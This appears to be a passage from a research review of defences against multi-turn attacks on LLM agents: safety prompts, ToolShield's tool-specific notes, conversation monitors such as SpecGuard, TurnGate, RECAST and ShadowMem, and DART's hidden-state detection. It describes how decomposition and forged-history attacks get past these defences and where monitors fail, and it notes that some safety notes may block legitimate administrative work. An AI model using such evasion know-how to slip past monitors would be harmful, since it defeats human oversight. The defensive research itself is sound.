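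Seven of those cells contain no defence, and researchers have documented attacks in three of the seven. The four empty cells that Chu names all involve attacks that last beyond a session or sit in the model or its software supply chain. One combines the tool layer with attacks planted in the model or its training data. Chu cautions that each cell count could be off by one or more papers, so the search may well have missed a defence in an "empty" cell. The grid also omits conference talks by practitioners and most company reports, so it can't show which defences are in use but unpublished.

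Multi-turn manipulation mostly belongs in Chu's class for attacks within one session. This class accounts for 42 of Chu's 144 assignments of papers to cells (a paper can be in more than one cell), including eight at the tool layer. These figures combine attacks, defences and benchmarks, so they can't be used to calculate a ratio of attack to defence research. The class is also an imperfect match because it includes a third party's instructions that persist for several turns, while Chu places all classical jailbreaks in the single-call class, so it is unclear where a user's gradual escalation would go.

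In their June 2026 survey, *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues make the much stronger claim that there is no research on multi-round defence for agents. This was already wrong, because Li, Yu and colleagues had published ToolShield, a defence for agents, in February together with the MT-AgentRisk benchmark. More work on multi-turn defence followed, though not all of it concerns tools. *CoopGuard* (April 2026), for example, is meant to protect language models against attacks that develop over several rounds.

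The mistake is probably due to the age of the evidence. Xu and colleagues drew mainly on literature from 2022 to 2025. Hossain and colleagues published in August 2026 but stopped collecting papers in December 2025, so their review can't include ToolShield either. Both reviews describe the field before much of the work on this problem appeared.

A weaker version of the claim has support. Hossain and colleagues found that tests of input filters commonly assume the whole attack fits into one prompt, and that few researchers test a defence against an attacker who adapts to it. They list multi-turn attacks as a remaining weakness of defences against prompt injection. A defence paper in their count may therefore offer no evidence about manipulation spread over several messages.

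Even a more recent search would leave the problem of how to classify papers that contain both attacks and defences. ToolShield, for example, shares a paper with MT-AgentRisk and its attacks. Under Zhang's rule, a coder would have to decide which contribution dominates, and might well put the paper in the category that the analysis leaves out, so the defence wouldn't be counted. X-Teaming raises the same difficulty, since its full title includes both "jailbreaks and defenses". Counting each contribution separately would solve this, but would give a defence tested in one section of an attack paper the same weight as one that a whole paper examines.

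## Does it help to warn or instruct the agent?

The easiest defence is to add a few sentences to the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives an agent before any conversation starts. This needs no retraining or extra software. Such instructions reduce the harm that agents do, and notes about the agent's particular tools reduce it further, but few of the tested agents became hard to manipulate.

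### A general warning

Talokar and colleagues added a short safety prompt to Qwen3-Next, the model that had done the most harm under STING, and repeated the attack with up to five plans per task. The AgentHarm score fell by a relative 37.3% on average across seven languages. In English it fell by 38.9%, which would take the score from 67.8 to about 41. That is still slightly higher than the 35.1 the model scored after a single request without the safety prompt.

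The warning also lowered the score on harmless tasks by 5.8%. Each of those tasks was a single request, so the test doesn't show how a warned agent behaves in a long, honest conversation.

Talokar and colleagues compared the warning with two filters that check messages. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, stops the agent when it labels a user's message as malicious. It lowered the harmful score by 3.8% in English and by 0.7% on average in the other six languages. OpenAI's moderation service, which checked both the attacker's messages and the agent's replies, lowered it by about 10% on average. Both filters barely affected harmless work, and Prompt Guard wrongly flagged only two English prompts. We would expect their weak effect on attacks from the payroll example.

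### Asking the agent to consider the whole sequence

A better instruction might tell the agent to look for harm that builds up over several steps. Li, He and colleagues tested this idea on STAC, in which the agent starts with a history where it seems to have cooperated already. They compared four prompts on GPT-4.1:

- *Spotlighting* replaces the spaces in the user's text with a special character, so that the agent can tell it apart from the developer's instructions.
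- *Failure Modes* lists ten kinds of mistake that agents make and tells the agent to avoid them.
- *Summarization* has the agent summarise what the user has been trying to achieve over the whole conversation.
- *Reasoning*, their main proposal, requires an analysis before every tool call. The agent lists everyone the call could affect, sets out the harms and benefits for each, and weighs them by severity and likelihood. It must consider the call together with all earlier requests and refuse if the harm outweighs the benefit.

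They also tested an adapted version of ToolShield, which gives the agent a list of safety notes. The table shows the results for all 483 cases.

| Defence on GPT-4.1 | Attack success, first live message | Attack success, third live message | Refusals, first | Refusals, third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Spotlighting | 85.3% | 92.5% | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Failure Modes | 85.1% | 93.2% | 4.6% | 2.5% |
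| Summarization | 79.3% | 87.0% | 9.3% | 6.0% |
| Reasoning | 58.6% | 86.7% | 29.8% | 5.8% |
| ToolShield, adapted | 68.5% | 78.1% | 13.5% | 8.3% |

Spotlighting marks text that the agent should treat with less authority. It was unlikely to help in STAC, where the attacker is the user, whom the agent is supposed to obey.

The Reasoning prompt had by far the largest effect on the first message, but most of that effect disappeared in later messages. GPT-4.1 refused about 144 attacks at first but only 28 by the third message. The agent probably reconsiders the request each time the attacker rewords it, and the attacker needs it to agree only once. A single-message test would have made this defence look much more effective than it is.

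The prompt also worked less well on other models. After one message, attacks succeeded 71.0% of the time against Qwen3-32B, 70.6% against Mistral-Small and 78.1% against Llama 3.3 70B. After three messages, the lowest success rate for any of the four prompts on these models was 74.3%, with Summarization on Mistral-Small. Attacks on the undefended models succeeded 91% to 94% of the time. The defended and undefended runs may not be fully comparable, because the attacker's first message looked harmful in 2% to 4% of the defended runs and about 0.5% of the undefended ones, even though the attacker had not yet seen a reply from the agent.

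Li, He and colleagues suggest that how well the Reasoning prompt works depends on how well the underlying model reasons, though they note that the models differ in other ways too. Talokar and colleagues found that reasoning helps, but that more reasoning isn't always safer. Under STING, the version of Qwen3-Next that reasons before answering did less harm than the version that doesn't, while GPT-5.1 was safer at medium reasoning effort than at either none or high.

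When Li, He and colleagues gave their attacking model the exact wording of the agent's defensive prompt and told it to bypass the defence, the attacks' final success rate fell by 7 to 10 points. The attacker began arguing against the defence, which gave the agent new reasons for suspicion. This is only weak evidence about the value of keeping a defence secret, because an attacker who knows the defence can always behave as if it didn't exist, and this one chose a worse strategy.

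### How ToolShield writes its notes

ToolShield, the defence that Li, Yu and colleagues published with MT-AgentRisk, replaces the general warning with notes about the tools the agent will use. Their reasoning is that safety training mostly teaches models to refuse harmful text, while the harm from a tool depends on what its functions do. The agent therefore tries out each new tool before deployment, in four steps:

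1. The agent reads the tool's documentation and asks of each function whether using it could change or damage anything. It drops functions that only read information. For the others, it lists possible harms and writes test cases, each as a single harmful request and as a sequence of turns that may involve its other tools.
2. It carries out the test cases in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment. The record shows every tool call and whether the agent refused, tried or completed the task.
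3. It summarises each run, including the signs of harm that it noticed or missed, and turns the summary into a general rule. Successful refusals count as well as failures.
4. It compares the rule with its existing notes and adds it, uses it to revise an old note, or discards it as already covered. Later tests run with the notes collected so far.

The finished list goes into the agent's context and stays the same in every conversation.

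With a file system, the input is a description of functions such as *read_file* and *write_file*. The agent sets *read_file* aside because reading changes nothing, but *write_file* needs tests because writing can destroy data. A hypothetical test might ask the agent to replace a customer list with an almost empty file, first in one message and then over several turns presented as a tidy-up. If the agent complies, the data is gone from the sandbox, and the summary records that the agent treated a destructive step as housekeeping.

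One note written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads, "Refuse to overwrite existing data files with empty or minimal content without explicit confirmation". The note also requires a backup and describes a user's order to skip safety checks as a sign of manipulation. Claude's other file-system notes cover invoices whose altered totals no longer match the items, and folders whose names suggest they are used to collect stolen data. The model wrote 12 notes for the file system, 21 for the browser, nine for the database and 26 for the terminal.

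Notes can make an agent act on a threat it has already recognised. In one case, DeepSeek-V3.2 without notes recognised that a command in a downloaded file was malicious, replied that it would wait for further instructions, and then ran the command when the user asked. With an instruction in its notes to refuse as soon as it found malicious content, it stopped after reading the file.

### Results, cost and transfer

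ToolShield lowered the success of multi-turn attacks on all six models in MT-AgentRisk, by an average of 30 percentage points.

| Model | Attack success without notes | With notes | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 21.9% | 50 |
| Seed-1.6 | 73.2% | 35.6% | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.9% | 55.1% | 30 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 78.1% | 54.3% | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.9% | 59.7% | 19 |
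| GPT-5.2 | 39.7% | 21.1% | 19 |

The starting rates for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are lower than the 51% and 88.6% in the paper's main text, because those two figures cover only the file-system tasks.

The notes helped some models much more than others. The attack success rate fell by almost half for GPT-5.2, even though it started lower, but by only about a quarter for Gemini 3 Flash, which started high. Results also varied by tool. With notes in place, attacks still succeeded on 56% of file-system tasks, averaged over the six models, compared with 33% of terminal tasks. Harmful file operations may be harder to pick out because moving and overwriting files is such ordinary work.

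On a sample of 100 tasks, generic safety instructions achieved more than half of ToolShield's reduction in attack success against Claude and half of it against Gemini. The instructions cut the attack success rate against Claude from 88% to 42%, and ToolShield cut it to 15%. For Gemini, the instructions cut the rate from 81% to 69%, and ToolShield cut it to 57%. Much of the remaining reduction seems to come from running the tests, because notes written from the documentation alone worked less well than the full method. LlamaFirewall, a guardrail system that checks both prompts and actions, lowered the attack success rate by only two or three percentage points.

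The notes also worked against attacks that people designed. Four professional testers, who had not seen the benchmark's attack patterns, each split 25 harmful tasks into several turns. Their attacks succeeded against Claude 93% of the time without notes and 18% with them.

The average cost of producing a note ranged from $0.16 with Gemini to $1.06 with Claude. The whole process cost about $338 for all six models, and nearly two thirds of that went on running the test cases. The only continuing expense is the extra text in the agent's context. The notes for all five tools together take up between 2,500 and 6,400 tokens (word fragments).

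A developer can also reuse notes written by a different model. On 100 multi-turn tasks, the attack success rate against Claude fell by 63 to 73 percentage points whichever model had written the notes, so notes from cheaper models gave Claude most of the protection that its own did. The agent that reads the notes seems to matter more than the one that writes them, but omissions in the notes still matter. In one case, Claude was using Gemini's notes, which did not mention credentials, and it wrote cloud access keys into a file after deciding that they were probably sample data. With its own notes, which covered credentials, it refused at the first message.

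### The cost to honest users

Li, Yu and colleagues found that the notes barely reduced the number of harmless tasks Claude completed. It completed 95.3% of 170 tasks without notes and 94.1% with them, and refused none in either condition. They also had a model look for notes that might be too strict and write a harmless task to test each one, and Claude completed all ten of these tasks.

Ten tasks are too few to show whether the notes get in the way of legitimate work, because some notes forbid things that people do for good reasons. One forbids ending a process by force, and another forbids deleting log entries, but a system administrator may need to do either as part of ordinary work. Whether the notes get in the way will depend on how literally the agent reads them and what jobs its users do.

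### Why so many attacks still succeed

An independent re-run found a similar reduction in attack success. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the published ToolShield notes to six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Average attack success on MT-AgentRisk fell from 84% to 55%. They counted a harmless conversation as completed if it did not end in a refusal, and by that measure completion was 91% with the notes and 93% without.

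Wang and colleagues count every harmful conversation that doesn't end in a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the agent tried the harmful task and failed. Their rates therefore can't be compared with the original ones, and the close match between 29 and 30 points is partly luck. They were also comparing ToolShield with their own method, DART, which warns the agent only when its internal state shifts towards harm and cut the attack success rate to 25%. But they reproduced ToolShield's original gain almost exactly, so there is no sign that they put it at a disadvantage.

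They attribute the remaining 55% to the notes being general and never changing. The agent reads the same list whether the user is planning a holiday or one step from stealing a database. In the payroll example, one of Claude's terminal notes contains the right rule, which is to refuse requests that combine reading sensitive files with sending their contents elsewhere. But the agent would still have to connect the folder in turn 5 with the salary table by itself.

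ToolShield's own results fit this explanation. With notes it had written itself, Gemini 3 Flash became 53 points less vulnerable to single harmful requests but only 24 points less vulnerable to multi-turn attacks, on samples of 100 tasks. It could evidently apply the rules when the harm was visible in one message, but often failed to when the harm was spread across several. Claude applied them in both cases, which suggests that a capable model can do some of the tracking itself. Across the six models, refusals were also rarest (36.1%) for attacks on data files that simply run a series of steps and let the effects build up, and most common (56.8%) for attacks that hide a harmful instruction in the system's state and trigger it later.

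Many of the notes also rely on giveaways, such as file names or web addresses that sound malicious. Attacks in the style of MT-AgentRisk often contain them. When Li, He and colleagues applied MT-AgentRisk's method in their own test environments, their judge rated 27.4% of the attacks' prompts as harmful in themselves, compared with none of STAC's. This may partly explain why the adapted ToolShield still let 78.1% of STAC attacks through, even though Li, He and colleagues had distilled its notes from earlier attacks in the same environments. The agent and the forged history also differed from those in ToolShield's own tests, so the gap between 78.1% and Claude's 21.9% can't be attributed to giveaways alone.

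## Can a monitor that reads the whole conversation catch an attack?

In tests on recorded chats, the best monitors that follow the whole conversation catch at least 90% of attacks, but they also flag between 3% and 11% of harmless conversations. Two such monitors did much worse against live attacks. They cut the attacks' success rate by only about a third. There is less evidence for agents with tools, although one monitor that checks each tool call before it runs cut the success rate of STAC's attacks from 100% to 8.3%.

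### From scoring messages to tracking a conversation

ToolShield leaves the agent to connect the steps of an attack by itself. A conversation monitor is a separate program that is meant to do this for it. The monitor keeps a record of the session, called the state, updates it at every turn, and steps in when the state meets a condition:

m_t = U(m_{t−1}, x_t), and stop at the first turn where C(m_t) is true

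Here x_t is the monitor's input at turn *t*, m_t is the state, U is the rule for updating it and C is the condition. The input always includes the user's message, and for some monitors it also includes the agent's draft reply or next tool call. A guardrail that scores each message alone is the special case where the state keeps nothing from earlier turns.

The simplest state is a running number. *SafeDream* (2026) uses CUSUM, a standard statistical method for detecting a small but lasting change. In its textbook form, the update is

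m_t = max(0, m_{t−1} + z_t − k)

where z_t is the latest risk score and *k* is an allowance for ordinary traffic. In the payroll example, every message scores 0.2. If *k* is also 0.2, the sum stays at zero and the monitor misses the leak. If *k* is 0.1, the sum reaches 0.5 at turn 5, but it would do the same after any five harmless messages with that score. The state therefore has to record content as well as scores, such as the fact that the project folder now holds salaries. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) makes a similar objection to several earlier monitors, which read the whole conversation but reduce it to a single score.

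Some tests can't reveal this weakness. *HRGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for relationship manipulation that intervenes when the current message's score is too high, the cumulative score is too high, or a fixed rule fires. In an approximate re-analysis of its results, the message score alone triggered the monitor about as often as all three conditions combined. The attackers' individual messages scored well above the threshold, so the monitor didn't need the cumulative score to flag them.

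The state also has to cover the whole attack. *SoK* (2026), which classifies multi-turn attacks by where they place their harmful intent, finds that the history of one session is enough to detect some types. Other types spread the intent over several branches of a conversation or over separate sessions, and a monitor has to link these to detect the pattern. A monitor that starts afresh with every new chat will miss attacks spread over separate sessions, however well it analyses each chat.

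### Finding the reply that completes the harm

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents TurnGate, a monitor that looks for the first reply that would give the user enough information to carry out a harmful goal. TurnGate reads the assistant's draft reply together with everything before it, then either delivers the draft or replaces it with a refusal.

For a harmful goal *g*, the turn to block is

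t* = min{t : Suff(x_t, g) = 1}

Suff equals 1 when the conversation, including the draft, contains enough for a capable person to achieve *g*. If that never happens, t* is infinite. Two users can send identical questions and have different values of t*, because one assistant replies with general safety advice and the other with a procedure. A monitor that sees only the users' messages can't distinguish these cases, so it has to block both or neither.

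Shen and colleagues train TurnGate with rewards and penalties that depend on timing. It receives a reward for blocking exactly at t* or letting a harmless conversation run to its end, and a penalty for blocking a harmless conversation, missing t*, or blocking too early. In one version, the penalty for blocking too early is c(1 − η/t*), where η is the turn at which TurnGate blocks. If t* is 5, the penalty is 0.2c for blocking at turn 4 and 0.8c for blocking at turn 1.

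This training needs conversations in which t* is known. To produce them, Shen and colleagues ran an automated attacker against commercial models. It tried different lines of questioning, backtracked when a model refused, and stopped when an evaluator judged it had enough information. They used 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity and 400 harmless ones with similar vocabulary, and generated 20 conversations for each goal, 16,000 in total. TurnGate is a small open model, Qwen3-4B, which they trained first on the turn labels and then by reinforcement learning, using the rewards and penalties.

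Shen and colleagues report that TurnGate balances safety and usefulness better than monitors that cannot see the draft, and that it refuses fewer harmless conversations. They tested it on recorded conversations and against live attackers who adapted to it. When it blocks at t*, it does so without delay, because the user never receives the decisive reply.

The evaluator that labels t* knows the attacker's goal, while TurnGate has to infer it. The paper describes its set-up as a proof of concept, and a block ends the conversation, so the tests don't show what a blocked attacker would do next. They also cover only chat, where the harm lies in the information. An agent acts before it finishes its reply, so TurnGate would have to check each tool call, and its training would need a new definition of the step that completes the harm.

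### Rules that a program can check

TurnGate's idea of a violation is buried in the weights of a neural network. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, instead write down the forbidden patterns in advance. Their monitor first uses fixed text matchers to turn each exchange into a set of true or false facts, from a list of 15. Examples are that the user states a harmful objective, or that the assistant gives procedural detail. A program then checks these facts against ten rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. One rule is

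F(harmful objective ∧ X(continuation ∧ Q))

F means "at some turn", X means "at the next turn" and ∧ means "and". Q is true if the reply has substance, includes at least one kind of usable detail, such as steps or a specific method, and is not an effective refusal. The rule matches a conversation in which the user states a harmful objective, in the next turn asks the assistant to go on, and gets a usable answer.

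The program that checks this rule has three states. It starts in "searching" and moves to "pending" when the user states a harmful objective. If the next exchange contains both a request to continue and a usable answer, the program moves to "violation" and stays there. If the assistant refuses, the program returns to "searching", or stays in "pending" if the user has stated the objective again. Four of the ten rules cover a single exchange, and the other six cover two consecutive ones. For longer gaps, one of the 15 facts records that the user is referring to an objective set in an earlier turn.

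Each alarm comes with the rule, the turns and the text that triggered it, so a reviewer can replay the decision. Li, Chen and colleagues prove that the program follows its rules exactly, but the proof doesn't cover the text matchers, which can still misclassify a sentence.

SpecGuard was tested on 10,075 conversations from two public sources, one of which has a Chinese and an English part. For each set, the table compares SpecGuard with whichever of four existing guard models caught the most attacks.

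| Test set | Attacks caught, SpecGuard | Attacks caught, best guard model | False alarms, SpecGuard | False alarms, same guard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 62.7% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 48.8% | 10.7% | 0.9% |
| SafeMTData | 90.7% | 58.3% | 3.6% | 6.5% |

The guard models judged each exchange alone, so this comparison can't show how much of SpecGuard's lead comes from using the history. In a more informative test, Li, Chen and colleagues kept the extracted facts the same and compared the four single-exchange rules with the full set of ten. The six cross-turn rules caught 25 more attacks on the Chinese set, 172 on the English set and 184 on SafeMTData, with 1, 14 and 5 more false alarms. These extra catches are between 1% and 11% of the attacks in each set, so the single-exchange rules found most attacks on their own. Many of these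 multi-turn attacks evidently include one exchange that shows both the user's aim and the assistant's help. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that many chatbot attacks still work without their early messages. The payroll leak has no single exchange that shows both, so these benchmarks are weak evidence of how well a monitor would catch it.

SpecGuard never raises an alarm over a suspicious request alone, because every rule requires usable content from the assistant. In live use, it would block the draft that completes a rule before the user sees it. The published results come from finished conversations and don't include an average delay, but the cross-turn rules increased the number of attacks detected by the halfway point. Checking takes about 14 milliseconds per turn on an Apple M4 processor. Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use the published rules to evade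 detection.

### Reasoning over summaries of turns

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and lets a neural network find the patterns in a large collection of examples. The researchers all work for Zscaler, a security company.

The detector's design reduces the computation needed to read long conversations. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. The detector accepts up to 24 messages of 256 tokens each, counting the user's and the assistant's messages separately. Processing them as a single text of 6,144 tokens would take about 37.7 million comparisons per layer. The detector instead encodes each message separately, which takes only about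 1.6 million (24 × 256²), and summarises each one as a list of numbers. A second, smaller network then compares the summaries and can also use individual words from any message.

Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, of which 5,856 were attacks.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Alarms that were real attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical transformer | 92.1% | 95.9% | 2.8% |
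| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 90.6% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 91.7% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, recent turns only | 36.2% | 88.5% | 3.4% |

The figures in the third column depend on attacks making up 42% of the test set, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic.

The comparison with Claude also favours the specialised detector. Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that overlapped with the training set, but both sets draw harmless chats from the same public collections and include some of the same types of artificial attack. The Claude models are general-purpose and did not have that training. A fairer comparison is with a version of the detector that averages the message summaries. That version caught 75.6% of attacks with 4.6% false alarms, so modelling how the messages relate to each other adds 16.5 percentage points to the share of attacks caught. When the second network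 received only the summaries and not the words, it still caught 90.8%, but false alarms rose to 5.1%. Hu and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms to harmless tutorials, which also progress step by step.

Decomposition, which builds an attack from harmless steps, accounts for only 2,095 of the 48,339 attacks in the training data, or about 4%. Half of the attacks disguise a harmful request as something legitimate, such as journalism or fiction. A monitor could therefore have a high average score and still perform poorly on decomposition attacks.

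Hu and colleagues define a measure of how early the detector raises an alarm but report no results for it. In their test, the detector receives everything up to the user's last message, including earlier replies that may already contain harmful content. The 92.1% is therefore the share of attacks it detects by the end of the conversation, when it may be too late to prevent harm.

### Other monitors for chat

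Researchers have proposed several other ways to represent a conversation. *THRD* (2026) needs no training and combines several judgements by language models. *TRACE* (2026) trains a model to reason about the user's intent before it answers. Li, Chen and colleagues describe G-Guard, which uses graphs, and *Cognitive Firewall* describes Temporal Context Awareness.

| Monitor | What it takes from the conversation | How it decides |
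|---|---|---|
| SafeDream | A learned estimate of safety that builds up over the turns | CUSUM raises the alarm, and in unclear cases the monitor also simulates an attack and a harmless continuation |
| THRD | The risk of the current message, the direction of the history and a review of the previous reply | One combined score in which older evidence counts for less |
| G-Guard | A graph that links the turns | It combines signs of intent across the graph |
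| Temporal Context Awareness | The whole conversation so far | It calculates a new risk score at every turn |
| TRACE | Cues in the history up to the latest user message | It weighs two hypotheses, chooses an action and fits its reply to the likely intent |

Li, Chen and colleagues quote figures from SafeDream's developers, who report that it catches 91.8% of attacks in SafeDialBench with 6.6% false alarms, and 89.7% in SafeMTData with 8.0%. These results are close to SpecGuard's, though the two teams used different test procedures.

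### Acting early or acting late

A monitor that acts early has little evidence. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, illustrate this with two conversations about car theft. The first four turns of each are about preventing theft, and the paper's monitor, RECAST, puts the risk at 0.11 or less in both. At turn 5, one user starts to combine the earlier answers into a description of a car's weak points, and RECAST's risk estimate rises to 0.85. At turn 6, the assistant gives that user a method of theft. A monitor that intervened before turn 5 would probably have stopped the honest user too.

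RECAST tries to act early anyway, by forecasting when a violation will happen. After each turn, it estimates the probability that the first violation will come one, two or three turns later, or not within three turns. It adds the first three probabilities to get a risk score and raises a warning when the score exceeds a set threshold. The forecast draws on recent turns, on older ones that the latest message makes relevant again, and on how both have changed since the previous turn. Lin and colleagues built a dataset of 10,000 conversations for it, half of them harmful.

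RECAST warned of 88.3% of violations, on average 2.41 turns ahead, and raised false alarms in 12.3% of harmless conversations. Raising the alarm threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 cut false alarms from 18.6% to 9.8%, but it also lowered the share of violations forecast from 91.8% to 85.7% and shortened the average warning from 3.32 turns to 2.07. Longer conversations had more false alarms because every turn is another chance to raise one. The rate was 5.3% for conversations of up to three turns and 19.3% for those of eight or more.

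The same monitor was much less effective at stopping live attacks. Across four attack methods and three chat models, it lowered average attack success from 71.5% to 45.9%. THRD lowered it to 45.7%, and RECAST combined with a separate guard model lowered it to 40.4%. Two of the attack methods were absent from RECAST's training data, but this can't fully explain the weaker result, because ActorAttack was in the data and its success against GPT-4o still fell only from 79.2% to 47.8%. A live attacker may also try another approach after a monitor's warning, which a recorded attack can't do. Lin and colleagues don't separate this effect from others, but the gap is a reason to be careful with detection rates from recorded conversations, including those of SpecGuard and the hierarchical transformer.

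A monitor that acts late has better evidence, but the harm may already be done. THRD reviews each reply only after the user has received it, then factors the result into its decision at the next turn. *THRD* argues that this delay is acceptable because one partly helpful reply rarely completes the harm. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives away information bit by bit, but an agent can cause the harm with a single payment or deletion.

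How much evidence a monitor should require before blocking an action depends on the harm each mistake would do. Suppose *p* is the probability that a pending action belongs to an attack, L is the harm from letting an attack through and D is the harm from stopping an honest user. The monitor should block when pL > (1 − p)D, or p > D/(D + L). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, it should block when *p* is above 50%. If a leak is nine times as harmful as an interruption, the threshold falls to 10%. An agent's monitor could therefore let a doubtful file search go ahead and still stop an equally doubtful email to an outsider, which a chat monitor with one threshold for everything can't do.

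### Monitors for agents with tools

The detection and defence rates above all come from chat, including those for RECAST, which Lin and colleagues present as a step towards safer agents. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested their monitor, ShadowMem, on agents that call tools. ShadowMem is named after the shadow stack, a protected copy of the addresses to which a running program should return. The computer checks this copy so that an attacker who overwrites the original cannot redirect the program.

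ShadowMem keeps a separate set of notes about safety alongside the agent's own memory. Before each tool call, it goes through two steps:

m_t = M(m_{t−1}, x_{t−1})

d_t, e_t = J(a_t | m_t)

First, a language model M updates the notes m with the latest step of the session, x, which consists of a tool call, its result and any new message from the user. Then a judge J reads the notes and the pending tool call a_t, and returns a decision d_t and a reason e_t. The call runs only if the judge approves it. In the payroll example, the notes after turn 3 might record that the project folder contains names and salaries. Before the email in turn 5 is sent, the judge would then have both relevant facts, the contents of the folder and the outside address.

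The notes also reduce how much text the judge has to read. If it reread the full record before every action, a session of 20 equally long steps would require it to read 210 steps' worth of text (1 + 2 + … + 20). With short notes, the total grows only in proportion to the number of steps. However, M may leave out a detail that becomes important later. Wang, Jiang and colleagues therefore train M and J together by reinforcement learning, so that M learns to keep what the judge will need.

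With Qwen3-4B in both roles, ShadowMem reduced the success rate of STAC's attacks from 100% to 8.3%. The agent still completed 94.4% of benign tasks, and the monitor used about 7,000 extra tokens per task. Against a persistent form of indirect prompt injection, ShadowMem reduced attack success to zero, and the agent completed 73.0% of benign tasks, about the same as without a defence. ShadowMem detected most attacks near their first step. With the adapted ToolShield notes, 78.1% of STAC's attacks on GPT-4.1 still succeeded. The set-ups differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a running record helps much more than a fixed list of warnings.

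The attackers in these tests could see what the agent did and adapt, but had no access to the defence. Wang, Jiang and colleagues also leave out attacks that plant false entries in an agent's memory or gradually shift its goals, both of which AgentLAB includes. The notes are only partly protected, because M writes them from a record that contains the attacker's own words. No test for malicious intent is as exact as a shadow stack's check that two addresses match.

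A simpler option is to look for known patterns of tool use. Wang, Jiang and colleagues describe AgentTrust, which compares the session with seven predefined attack chains before it allows a tool call. Like SpecGuard, which takes a similar approach, it misses attacks that aren't on its list.

Forecasting may be more useful for agents than for chatbots, because an agent's next step can be irreversible. In the *Speculative Safety Honeypot*, small language models simulate what the agent might do next and build a tree of possible futures for an existing detector to examine. After turn 3 of the payroll example, the agent might send the folder to the payroll manager in one branch and to a stranger in another. When the agent takes its real next step, the system removes the branches that no longer fit. Almost any session with access to files and email has some harmful branch, so the method depends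 on how well the small models estimate the likelihood of each branch. If they overestimate it for harmful branches, the system will flag ordinary work.

Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) address this in *JANUS* by training the forecast and the safety decision together. Their guard model first predicts what could follow from an unfinished trajectory, then judges safety from both the trajectory and the prediction. Training rewards a prediction for how much it improves the judgement. The training trajectories come from simulated agents, so the guard's performance will depend partly on how closely those simulations match real users and attackers.

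## Can the model's internal state reveal an attack?

A model's internal state can reveal an attack to some extent. DART, a monitor that measures how each new message or tool result shifts a model's internal state, caught every attack in one test on six open models and 60% to 85% of attacks in another. But its developers have not tested it against an attacker who knows about it. A related detector that looked nearly perfect on machine-written chats did much worse on real ones.

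### Hidden states and safety directions

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. The last token's hidden state can draw on all the text before it, so it works as a rough summary of the session so far. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

We can treat such a list as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Some properties of a text correspond roughly to directions in this space. To find a direction for safety, researchers average the lists from harmful sessions and subtract the average of the lists from harmless ones. To measure how far a new message moves the model along this direction, they multiply the message's list by the direction's, number by number, and add up the products. This sum is called the projection.

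As an invented example, suppose the hidden state has two numbers instead of 4,096. If the safety direction is (0.6, 0.8) and a message moves the hidden state by (0.5, 0.25), the projection is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.5. A larger move of (0.8, −0.6) has a projection of zero because it is at right angles to the safety direction. A high projection means only that the change resembles those in the harmful examples, perhaps for reasons that have little to do with harm.

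### How DART adds up the shifts

Wang, Zhang and colleagues published DART ("detect, attribute and remind over representation transitions") in October 2026 and compared it with ToolShield's fixed notes. DART reads the hidden states of the agent's own model and divides the session into segments. Each segment is a new user message, tool result or document, plus anything the agent has written since the previous segment.

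Let h_0 be the hidden state after the developer's instructions alone, and h_{i+1} the state after segment *i*. The segment's transition is the change it causes:

δ_i = h_{i+1} − h_i

The segment's score is the projection of this change on the safety direction *u*, and DART keeps a running sum of the scores:

r_i = δ_i · u

A_t = r_0 + r_1 + … + r_t

For three segments, the transitions add up to (h_1 − h_0) + (h_2 − h_1) + (h_3 − h_2). The states h_1 and h_2 each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave h_3 − h_0. The same happens for any number of segments:

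A_t = (h_{t+1} − h_0) · u

The running sum is therefore the total displacement along the safety direction since the start. It is the same whether an attacker reaches the final state in many small steps or one large one. DART could calculate the sum from the first and latest states alone. It needs the separate scores only to find which segment contributed most.

### Why the plain sum fails

Subtracting one average from the other ensures that harmful transitions score higher on average than harmless ones, but harmless ones can still score above zero. In an invented example, each harmless turn adds 0.05 to the score and a single harmful message adds 0.6. Twenty harmless turns add up to 1.0, so a long harmless session scores higher than a short attack. Any threshold low enough to catch the attack would also flag the harmless session.

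The sum can also drift downward. In a diagnostic run on two Qwen models with ASEval, one of the two benchmarks, harmless transitions scored well below zero on average. The sum therefore fell as the session went on and was highest at the first segment, before the attack had begun.

Wang and colleagues call their remedy denoising. It makes two changes to the safety direction. The first removes the harmless average. If *b* is the direction of the average harmless transition, with length 1, the new safety direction is

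u′ = u − (u · b) b

The average harmless transition now has a projection of zero. In the invented example, the projections of twenty harmless turns would add up to about zero, while the harmful message would keep most of its 0.6 unless it pointed the same way as *b*.

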